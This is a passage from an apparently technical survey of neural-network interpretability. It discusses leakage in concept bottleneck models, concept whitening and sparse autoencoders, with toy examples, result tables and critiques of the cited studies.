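The simplest remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". The zebra and the tiger then both get a 1, and f can't separate them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this a hard bottleneck, while a soft one passes on probabilities. Their hard model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities, computes an answer for each set and averages the answers.

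A hard model that predicts each concept separately can produce impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive version, which uses the concepts it has already predicted as input for the later ones. They tested the models on the birds and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 based on patients' vital signs. The table shows how often each model got every concept right at once and how often it got the answer right.

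| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: answer | Birds: all concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 classified the species correctly for 82 per cent of the birds but predicted all 112 attributes correctly for only one bird in a thousand. A hard bottleneck is about 3 points less accurate on the birds than the best soft model, and the autoregressive version narrows the gap to 1 point.

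The comparison isn't entirely fair, because on the birds the hard models had a larger f and trained for at least 2.5 times as many passes through the data. This may explain why the plain hard model predicted concepts so much better than the soft independent one. The success of the autoregressive version on the birds may also depend heavily on the shared labels, since the first few predictions narrow down the species and therefore the remaining attributes. The gain of 2 to 3 points for the concepts on the hospital data is probably more typical. Each training pass there took about seven times as long as for a soft model.

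The models differed most when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones. The hard and independent models improved, while the soft sequential and joint models got worse and still made mistakes even when every concept was correct. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped sequential and joint models on the same bird photographs, so whether corrections hurt seems to depend on details of training and on how a correction sets the unit's value.

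Hard concepts reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. In the experiment with random planes, 100 meaningless yes-or-no values were enough for 78 per cent accuracy. Making the units uncorrelated doesn't eliminate leakage either, as Mahinpei and colleagues found for concept whitening, because two uncorrelated numbers can still contain a lot of information about each other.

### Side channels and information penalties

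If the list of concepts is incomplete, a hard bottleneck will be inaccurate however well it predicts them. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that learn whatever else the answer requires. A small extra network can estimate these units from the named concepts alone, which lets users turn the side channel off when they need an answer based entirely on named concepts. The same network makes it possible to estimate how much the list covers:

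completeness = I(answer; concepts) ÷ I(answer; concepts and input)

A concept list with only "striped" has a completeness of 0 for telling zebras from tigers, and adding "orange" raises it to 1. When the researchers trained models on part of the concept list, the side channel made hard models about as accurate as soft joint ones. Corrections still worked, though somewhat less well on the birds when only one or two groups of concepts were involved. However, the side channel leaves part of the answer unexplained, and turning it off to get a full explanation brings back the loss in accuracy.

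Almudévar and colleagues instead keep continuous readings and aim to minimise I(reading; input | concept), the information a unit's reading contains about the input beyond whether the concept is present. In practice, they set a target reading of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalise the squared distance from that target. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 during training.

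The readings 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to raw scores of 2.20 and 1.39. With that much noise, a threshold halfway between the scores would identify the animal only about 66 per cent of the time, and the penalty then pulls both scores towards 3. A correction can set the unit to its target. But if the penalty works perfectly, the answer can only be as accurate as the list of concepts allows, as with hard concepts.

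### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. He also led the work on concept embeddings, which leak by design. He points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and is stored separately from the part of the representation that a correction changes. In the zebra example, this would mean storing the colour outside the "striped" unit, so that the model still predicts "tiger" after someone confirms the tiger's stripes.

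To encourage this, he adds to the training loss the answer loss computed with every named concept set to its true value. This term penalises f for mistakes that remain after a full correction. He tested it on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes, using a bottleneck with 500 extra unnamed units. The model identified species with 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independent bottleneck. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck and responded better to corrections. Without the new term, large bottlenecks of this kind hardly responded to corrections.

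The named concepts also seemed to play a similar role in both models. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. However, 500 units with small weights can together outweigh five with large ones, and much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the answer the named concepts explain.

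He also argues that no bottleneck, leaky or not, can fully explain its answers if its concept list is incomplete. This seems only partly right. An independent bottleneck's answer follows from its concept readings and f's weights, so a user can retrace it even when it is wrong. In a leaky model, the same readings may lead to different answers for reasons that no named concept describes.

Espinosa Zarlenga's results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they don't show that a bottleneck is interpretable by construction. The design guarantees that the answer passes through certain units, but what those units mean depends on the training method and the list of concepts, so it has to be tested for each model. He accepts that leakage can make corrections unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of data and help a model exploit accidental clues, though he regards such shortcuts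 as a general problem of neural networks. They would still be a serious problem for a hospital that chose a bottleneck in order to notice such clues.

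## Can a layer's axes be tied to concepts without a bottleneck?

A bottleneck restricts the model to a list of concepts, and a short list either lowers accuracy or encourages leakage. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) instead keep a layer at its full width and rotate its axes so that a few match named concepts. Later layers can freely use the unnamed axes too. One of their networks had a layer with two named axes and 510 unnamed ones, so it could reach an answer without using the concepts.

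### Centre, decorrelate, rotate

Concept whitening replaces batch normalisation, a standard component that shifts and scales each unit to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Whitening also removes the correlations between units. For activations z with average μ and covariance matrix Σ:

whitened activations = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Many matrices W meet this condition, because whitened data stay uncorrelated however one rotates them. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose a rotation Q, whose columns q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes:

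output = QᵀW(z − μ)

The analyst supplies example images for each concept, which need not come from the data the network classifies. The rotation should make each concept's examples respond as strongly as possible along their own axis:

maximise the sum over concepts j of [average of qⱼ · W(z − μ) over the examples of concept j], subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition QᵀQ = I keeps every axis at length one and at right angles to the others.

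In the toy layer, the average activations are (0.8, 0.4). A single matrix with rows (2, −1.5) and (0, 2.5) does both the whitening and the rotation:

| Image | Activations | Minus the average | Stripes axis, grass axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stripes only | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (1, −1) |
| B, grass only | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−1, 1) |
| C, both | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| D, neither | (0, 0) | (−0.8, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |

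Each axis now matches its concept exactly. The striped images average 1 on the first axis and the grass images average 1 on the second, so the objective reaches 2, its maximum here. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees would leave them uncorrelated but lower the objective to 1.41. The zebra score becomes 1.5 + 1 × stripes axis + 0.5 × grass axis. Grass has a positive weight, so changing image C's grass value from 1 to −1 lowers the score from 3 to 2, as it should.

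The network learns its ordinary task with the rotation fixed. After every 20 batches, one step adjusts the rotation using the concept images, with everything else fixed. This step uses the Cayley transform, which keeps the axes exactly at right angles.

The concept images therefore only rotate the axes. Unlike the labels in a jointly trained bottleneck, they don't directly train the earlier layers to recognise the concepts, and a rotation can't add information that the layer lacks. In the second layer of the image classifier ResNet18, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background, while in the sixteenth it responded to aeroplanes. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but the order reversed in later ones.

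The pattern an early layer's axis appears to capture also depends on how the analyst reduces the grid of activations to one number per image. With a plain average, images with dense textures scored highest on the second layer's "person" axis. With the method Chen and colleagues preferred, which averages the maximum from each small region, the highest-scoring images on that axis had dark backgrounds with vertical lights.

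### The case against unshaped layers

Chen and colleagues object that TCAV assumes a trained layer keeps concepts apart, although nothing in its training made it do so. If all the activations lie far from the origin, the directions from the origin to any two groups of images are almost the same. Adding 10 to both units of the toy layer raises the cosine similarity of images A and B (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) from 0.6 to over 0.99. Centring the data fixes this, but if the activations form a long, thin cloud, two unrelated concepts can still point in roughly the same direction.

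To measure the problem, they compared how ResNet18 represents images of seven kinds of object. The ratio in the table is the similarity between images of different concepts divided by the similarity between images of the same concept.

| Layer | Average similarity of different concepts | Ratio to similarity within concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary, with an extra loss for classifying the concepts | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
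| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The middle row shows that training units to recognise concepts doesn't necessarily give the concepts separate directions.

But the figures are weaker evidence against TCAV than they look. They measure similarity from the origin, while a linear probe can separate two sets of images wherever they lie relative to it. Adding 10 to every unit shifts the probe's boundary but doesn't rotate it, so the concept activation vector (CAV) stays the same. The figures also imply that whitening reduces the similarity between two images of the same concept from about 0.79 to about 0.14. Whitening therefore makes all images less alike, though it has a larger effect on images of different concepts.

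*ICON decomposition* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment on photographs of faces. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, because both occur almost only in pictures of men. Steering an image generator towards neckties also added moustaches. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate such vectors after training, without changing the model. One way is to force them to right angles, but in the toy layer this would misplace at least one of the stripes and grass directions, because they overlap. Whitening avoids this by changing the space, so that stripes add (2, 0) and grass adds (0, 2).

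### Accuracy, purity and importance

Chen and colleagues added whitening to four networks already trained to classify scenes in Places365, a large photo collection, and trained each for one more pass through the data. They took the concepts, three at a time, from 80 kinds of object in another collection, COCO.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
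| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy hardly changes, probably because the whitening and the rotation are both exactly reversible and so remove no information from the layer. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

They then measured each axis's purity, which is how reliably it ranks images of its own concept above images of the other 79, scored as an AUROC. In the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, purity was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the whitened axes were generally purer than TCAV's vectors and the best single filter of an ordinary network.

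The comparison may be unfair to TCAV. Its classifiers learned to separate cropped objects from random Places365 photographs, which show whole scenes, but the test measured how well they separated one kind of cropped object from the others. A vector that partly encoded "cropped object" would do well in training and badly in the test. The gap might be smaller with better-matched negative images.

Whitening also allows a simple test of whether the network uses an axis. The test shuffles the axis's values among the test images and divides the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the axis made no difference. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly hurt recognition of airfields but not bedrooms, and shuffling "book" hurt recognition of libraries. Unlike a TCAV score, this ratio reflects the size of an effect, but it can understate a concept's importance if unnamed axes carry some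 of the same information.

The unnamed axes mattered in a test where the network had to detect malignancy in 9,058 images of skin lesions. The two named concepts were a patient's age under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm across. Shuffling showed that age was irrelevant and that size was more important than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis, number 76, was unnamed. It seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, and doctors regard an irregular border as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues suggest having a physician label irregular borders so that they can have their own axis. A bottleneck with the same two concepts could have used the borders only through leakage.

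### Correlated concepts

Suppose that stripes and grass still appear in half of the toy images each, but that 40 per cent of the images now show both, 40 per cent neither, and 10 per cent each of the two alone. The correlation r between the concepts is then 0.6. Whitening requires a correlation of 0 between the axes, so they can't both match their concepts. The rotation that maximises the objective gives:

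correlation of an axis with its own concept = (√(1 + r) + √(1 − r)) ÷ 2

correlation of an axis with the other concept = (√(1 + r) − √(1 − r)) ÷ 2

These are 0.95 and 0.32 for r = 0.6, and 0.85 and 0.53 for r = 0.9. A wider layer wouldn't help, because the two directions that perfectly predict stripes and grass would still have a dot product of r after whitening.

| Image | Share of images | Stripes axis | Grass axis |
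|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 10% | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Grass only | 10% | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| Both | 40% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 40% | −0.79 | −0.79 |

The value on the stripes axis is now twice as large for stripes on bare ground as for the same stripes on grass. All four values on that axis are different, so it is possible to tell from that axis alone whether there is grass. An intervention that raises the stripes axis while holding the grass axis fixed also adds grass, a third as much as it adds stripes.

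Chen and colleagues recognise that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They propose sorting the axes into general topics. Axes from different topics would stay uncorrelated, but axes within a topic could correlate, so the covariance matrix would be block-diagonal instead of the identity. With stripes and grass in one block, both axes could match their concepts exactly. The analyst would have to decide in advance which concepts belong together, and correlations between topics would cause the same problem as before.

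### An independent test

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, measured how much each concept's representation gives away about the *other* concepts. They train a small network to predict concept j from the representation of concept i, record its AUROC, and repeat this for all pairs. They do the same with the true labels, which allows for correlations that really exist in the data:

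impurity = (2 ÷ number of concepts) × √(sum of squared differences between the two sets of AUROCs)

In the correlated toy example, the true label for stripes predicts grass with an AUROC of 0.8, but the stripes axis predicts it with an AUROC of 1. The values are the same when grass is used to predict stripes, so the impurity is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. When the concepts are uncorrelated, the impurity is 0.

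On three artificial datasets, bottlenecks had the lowest impurity, while whitened axes were at least as impure as representations learned without concept labels. The methods ranked the same whether the concepts were independent or correlated, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. The alignment objective rewards an axis for a high average on its own concept but does little to stop it from responding to other things. These were small networks on simple data, but the result is evidence against assuming that an axis represents only the concept it is named after.

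### Trees, groups and anchors

In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) arrange the concepts in a tree. Images of a parent concept, such as "apple", should also respond along the axes of its children, and a second loss keeps related children closer together than distant ones. On 9,173 pictures of crops, fruit and weeds, plain whitening hardly separated Melrose from Fuji apples, and in an early layer the five pictures with the strongest "Melrose" response all showed weeds. Chen and colleagues could separate buses from cars with their axes, but they trained seven concepts at a time, not 21 as here. Adding the tree separated the apples better. Accuracy was 69.5 per cent with the tree and 69.3 without, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs.

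Rudin's group at Duke University has since returned to the unnamed axes in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026). Their method divides the axes into groups such as "beak" or "nape", each with some named axes and at least one unnamed one. When an image is labelled only as showing some kind of nape, training strengthens the response of whichever axis in the nape group already responds most. When the researchers withheld the label for blue napes, the unnamed axis came to respond to blue-naped birds.

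With 36 detailed concepts on the bird photographs, purity rose from 0.67 with plain whitening to 0.82. On Places365, where the groups were distinct kinds of object, the advantage largely disappeared in the deeper layers. A separate evaluation on the birds gave 0.87 when each concept competed only within its own group and 0.62 when it competed with all the other concepts. The 0.62 is hard to reconcile with the 0.82, since both come from a ResNet18 with the same list of concepts.

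Barton and colleagues also report higher purity than a bottleneck (0.82 against 0.77 on the birds). This is compatible with the independent test because an axis can rank its own concept well, which Barton and colleagues measure, while also carrying information about other concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure. The tree and group methods both still decorrelate every pair of axes, so neither is the block-diagonal remedy. Even "apple" and "Fuji apple", which are correlated by definition, must have uncorrelated axes.

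Other researchers have applied concept whitening to graph networks, which process atoms and bonds instead of pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a version whose axes stand for molecular properties, and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses the method on materials.

Whitening can tie some axes to concepts without concept examples. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens a trained CLIP model with one fixed linear step that leaves its matching scores unchanged. Some of the axes then correspond to animals, vehicles, plants and food, while others remain mixed. Because nobody chooses the concepts in advance, an analyst who needs an axis for "striped" may not get one.

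*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) drops whitening but still reserves a few directions for concepts. A forum post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, explains that training puts all activations on a sphere, pushes them apart, and pulls the few labelled examples of a concept, such as "red", towards a direction fixed in advance. These labels shape the representation itself, unlike the concept images in whitening. With labels on less than 0.1 per cent of the data, the researchers could suppress a colour, or delete it from the weights, with little effect on other colours. So far they have shown this only in small networks that reconstruct colours, where the concepts are far simpler than "striped".

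## How does a sparse autoencoder split a layer into features?

A layer with 512 units has at most 512 independent axes, so whitening can't give every concept in a large vocabulary its own axis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a list much longer than the number of units. The SAE is a small second network trained on a finished model's activations, without concept labels or chosen examples. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. People work out what each feature responds to after training.

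### The encoder and the decoder

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths. For activations x:

strength of feature i = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The result is a long list of strengths, most of them zero and none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, turns these strengths back into activations:

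rebuilt activations = c + sum over features i of (strengthᵢ × dᵢ)

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is another learned offset.

In the toy layer, an SAE with one entry each for stripes and grass has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and zero offsets. The encoder weights that give the right strengths are (1, −0.75) for stripes and (0, 1.25) for grass. Image B, at (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for stripes and 1 for grass. Image C, at (1.6, 0.8), gets 1 for both.

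The encoder weights point in the same directions as the widest-margin CAVs, (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), and the decoder directions are the differences of means. An SAE therefore has one vector for detecting a feature and another for what the feature adds to the activations. TCAV uses a single vector for both, which is why its sign for grass was wrong.

Some early SAEs also used one vector for both. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) did this partly to halve the memory required. It works badly in the toy layer, where the vector (1, 0) gives image B a stripes strength of 0.6. An offset of −0.6 removes this error but also cuts the strength for image A from 1 to 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues saw no harm from sharing the vector in the residual stream, but they did see some in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer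 that process each token separately. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) starts training with the two vectors aligned and then lets them diverge.

### The loss

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength:

loss = ‖x − rebuilt activations‖² + λ × sum over features i of (strengthᵢ × length of dᵢ)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. Without the length of dᵢ in the penalty, the SAE could halve every strength, double the length of every direction and rebuild the same activations with half the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues instead prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

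The penalty distinguishes between two pairs of directions that matrix factorisation could not separate. Over the four toy images, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) need a total strength of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) need 1 + 1.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The loss is therefore lower for the first pair, which is the correct one.

The sparsity penalty also favours reading the ambiguous activations (0.6, 0.8) as grass, which is usually right, because the penalty is 1 for grass and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for faint stripes with water.

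Finding the sparsest code for given activations is computationally intractable in general, and a single weighted sum with a ReLU only approximates it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) consider this weakness partly an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot access.

### A feature for "striped on grass"

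Two entries are enough for the toy layer, but a third that points straight at image C can lower the loss further. The length of (1.6, 0.8) is √3.2, or about 1.79, so the new entry rebuilds image C with a strength of 1.79, while stripes and grass together need a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2.

| Image | Strengths with two entries | Strengths with three entries |
|---|---|---|
| A, stripes only | stripes 1 | stripes 1 |
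| B, grass only | grass 1 | grass 1 |
| C, both | stripes 1, grass 1 | "striped on grass" 1.79 |
| D, neither | none | none |

An ordinary encoder can produce the right-hand column exactly. The weights are (1, −2) for stripes, (−1, 2) for grass, and (1.79, 0.89) with an offset of −1.79 for the third entry.

Merging lowers the sparsity penalty for any two concepts that occur together, not only stripes and grass, because a straight line to a point is always shorter than a route in two legs. The reduction is even larger for two concepts at right angles (1.41 instead of 2). Merging is limited by room in the dictionary. Each use of the merged entry for stripes and grass lowers the penalty by only 0.21 × λ, while an entry for a concept missing from the dictionary would reduce the reconstruction error, usually by more. Merging should therefore become more attractive as dictionaries grow, especially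 for concepts that often appear together. McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether SAEs on real models learn such spurious combinations, which other researchers have found in toy models.

In the zebra score, stripes and grass are two concepts that add together. The larger SAE still learns three separate patterns, because they give a lower loss and that loss does not depend on how the model uses the activations. An analyst who looked up the "stripes" entry for image C would find it at zero and might conclude that the picture has no stripes.

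I think this is the main reason not to treat features as the model's basic parts without further tests. They describe the activations compactly, but the most compact description may not match how the model's own computation is divided.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

A penalty on total strength also makes the SAE systematically underestimate strengths. With λ = 0.2, the loss for image A is lowest at a strength of 0.9, because raising the strength from 0.9 to 1 adds more to the penalty than it reduces the error.

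TopK SAEs drop the penalty on strength and instead keep the k largest strengths, setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, keep values above it unchanged, and set lower values to zero. Their penalty is on the *number* of active features. A small shift in a threshold usually leaves this number unchanged, so ordinary gradients don't show which way to move the threshold, and training uses a smoothed estimate. For the Gemma 3 language models, McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared distance from a target number of active features to set the sparsity in advance.

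Both variants separate choosing which features are active from estimating their strength, so image A can have its full strength of 1. Both still reward merging, because image C needs two active features with separate entries but only one with a merged entry. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can't rebuild image C without a merged entry.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, address this merging problem. They order the dictionary and require the first few entries to rebuild the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the first group consists of stripes and grass. In the three-entry code, both are zero for image C, so the first group would leave a squared error of 3.2. Stripes and grass therefore have to stay active for that image, which leaves the merged entry nothing to add. But if the first group had room for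 three entries, training would favor merging again, and nobody knows the right group sizes for a real model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, a related fault in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one is active.

Besides the variant, the designer chooses the dictionary's size and its sparsity, usually measured as the average number of features active per token. A larger dictionary allows finer distinctions, and more active features reduce the reconstruction error but leave more for a person to read. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, increasing either number improved reconstruction with little effect on how interpretable the features were. For most purposes, Google DeepMind recommends a dictionary of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token.

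### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many entries as the layer had units. They had a language model describe 150 features from each method and scored the descriptions. In the early layers, SAE features scored far above single units, random directions and directions from principal component analysis (PCA). The lead shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

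They also gave the models sentences in which Alice hands something to Bob, and replaced feature strengths with those from a sentence about Vanessa until the predictions changed to match. They had to replace fewer SAE features than PCA components. However, the sparser dictionaries never matched the target predictions as closely, because they rebuilt the activations less accurately.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 entries most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic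 text. No single neuron behaved like this feature.

To check more typical features, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a guess about the typical neuron. Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence, though the gap is very large.

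Larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. One of the dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

These look a lot like "striped on grass", but some of the finer features also had different effects on the model's output. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a finer one for "the" in machine-learning texts did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Where this happens, the split follows a distinction that the model uses. The toy zebra score, by contrast, adds 2 for stripes with or without grass.

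Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the method would scale to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries in each SAE were active per token. Many features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to both insecure code and discussions of it.

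About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's entries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35 per cent in the middle dictionary and 2 per cent in the smallest. The eightfold increase from 4 million to 34 million entries therefore raised the number of live entries only about fourfold, from roughly 2.7 million to 12 million. The rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary seemed to need to be to have a feature for it.

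### Released suites and their uses

Few groups train SAEs on large models from scratch now that laboratories publish suites of them. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million entries per dictionary. All its SAEs use JumpReLU and an extra penalty that eliminates features active on more than a tenth of tokens. It also includes transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace a computation from feature to feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in SAEs, also draws on Llama Scope, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 or 128,000 entries per dictionary.

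*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) releases TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs have 32,000 to 128,000 entries, with k set to 50 or 100. An additional loss term kept the number of dead features negligible in almost all of them, so the 65 per cent dead features reported by Templeton and colleagues is no longer typical.

The Qwen Team mostly uses the features as tools. If two benchmarks activate largely the same features, they probably test the same abilities, and checking this doesn't require running many models on both. Features that respond to toxic text serve as a toxicity classifier in several languages. During fine-tuning, a penalty on features for a particular language makes the model less likely to switch into that language mid-answer. Other researchers use SAEs to detect hallucinations (*HalluSAE* (2026)), to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model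 (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)), and to match symbolic items such as the classes of a knowledge graph (*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026)). Most of these uses don't need features to be basic parts, since a toxicity classifier, for example, can work well with ten overlapping features for insults.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image features and found entries for "striped", "fog" and "asleep". The "asleep" entry responded to sleeping animals of various species. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also applies an SAE to an image encoder.

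Google DeepMind has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it publishes the largest suite of them. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in applying SAEs to tasks such as debugging strange model behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE.

### How features get their names

Training produces directions identified only by number. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and not every feature meets that definition.

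People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of features individually, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. CLIP allows a shortcut because it represents images and words in the same space. Rao and colleagues name each feature after the word, out of 20,000, whose representation lies closest to the feature's direction. The method always returns a name, even if the right word isn't in the vocabulary. In their user study, people found the images for SAE features more consistent than those for CLIP's own neurons, but the images seemed less consistent when the feature lay further from its word.

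There are several ways to score a name:

| Test | What the language model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues) | Predicts the feature's strength on new text from the description | Correlation with the true strengths |
| Classification (McDougall and colleagues) | Picks the texts on which the feature is active from a shuffled list | Accuracy of the picks |
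| Rating (Templeton and colleagues) | Judges how well the description fits text on which the feature is active | 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match) |
| Output (Bricken and colleagues) | Predicts which next tokens the feature makes more likely | Accuracy, with 50% for guessing |

On the output test, features averaged 74 per cent and neurons 58 per cent.

Scores from the simulation test vary a lot. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest of these scores went to a feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A good score means that the description predicts the feature's activity, so a feature with several meanings can score well if its description lists them.

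The choice of test examples also matters. Many neurons appear to have one meaning when judged only by the inputs that activate them most, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of strengths. Even this sampling doesn't catch a feature that is inactive when it should be active. The "stripes" entry in the three-entry dictionary is active only for image A, and a language model would naturally name it "stripes". Over all four images, the name makes one mistake (image C) and its correlation with the true strengths is 0.58. But if the test consisted of images like A and random images, most of which show neither stripes nor grass, the name would look nearly perfect. It would also get full marks on a rating test, because every image that activates the feature has stripes.

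The Arabic feature, for example, missed several instances of the prefix "al-", on which another Arabic feature was active instead. Bricken and colleagues found this by looking at all the features active on a piece of text. It is sensible to do the same when relying on a feature's name to show that a concept is absent.

Some features, particularly in the last layers, are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Cunningham and colleagues think this may partly explain the low scores in those layers, and note that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token. A feature's name may also fit only the kind of text it came from. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits the public labels for Gemma 3 by changing the language, script and wording of the text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language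 Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey naming methods and see a growing demand for stricter evaluation based on causal effects.

### What it costs, and what the features leave out

The computing power needed to train an SAE rises with the number of features times the number of training steps. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features sharper, so they used 8 billion activation vectors for a one-layer model. Small studies use less data. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B on about 50 million tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters for the suite. A CAV, by comparison, needs perhaps a hundred labelled examples.

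Using a published SAE takes far fewer computing resources. For Gemma-2-9B, an encoder with 131,072 entries takes up about 0.9 gigabytes and fits with the model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. But the decoder is equally large, so SAEs of this size for all 42 layers would have about 39 billion parameters in total, over four times as many as the model itself.

No SAE of this kind rebuilds the activations perfectly. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

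fraction unexplained = squared error of the SAE ÷ squared error of always predicting the average activations

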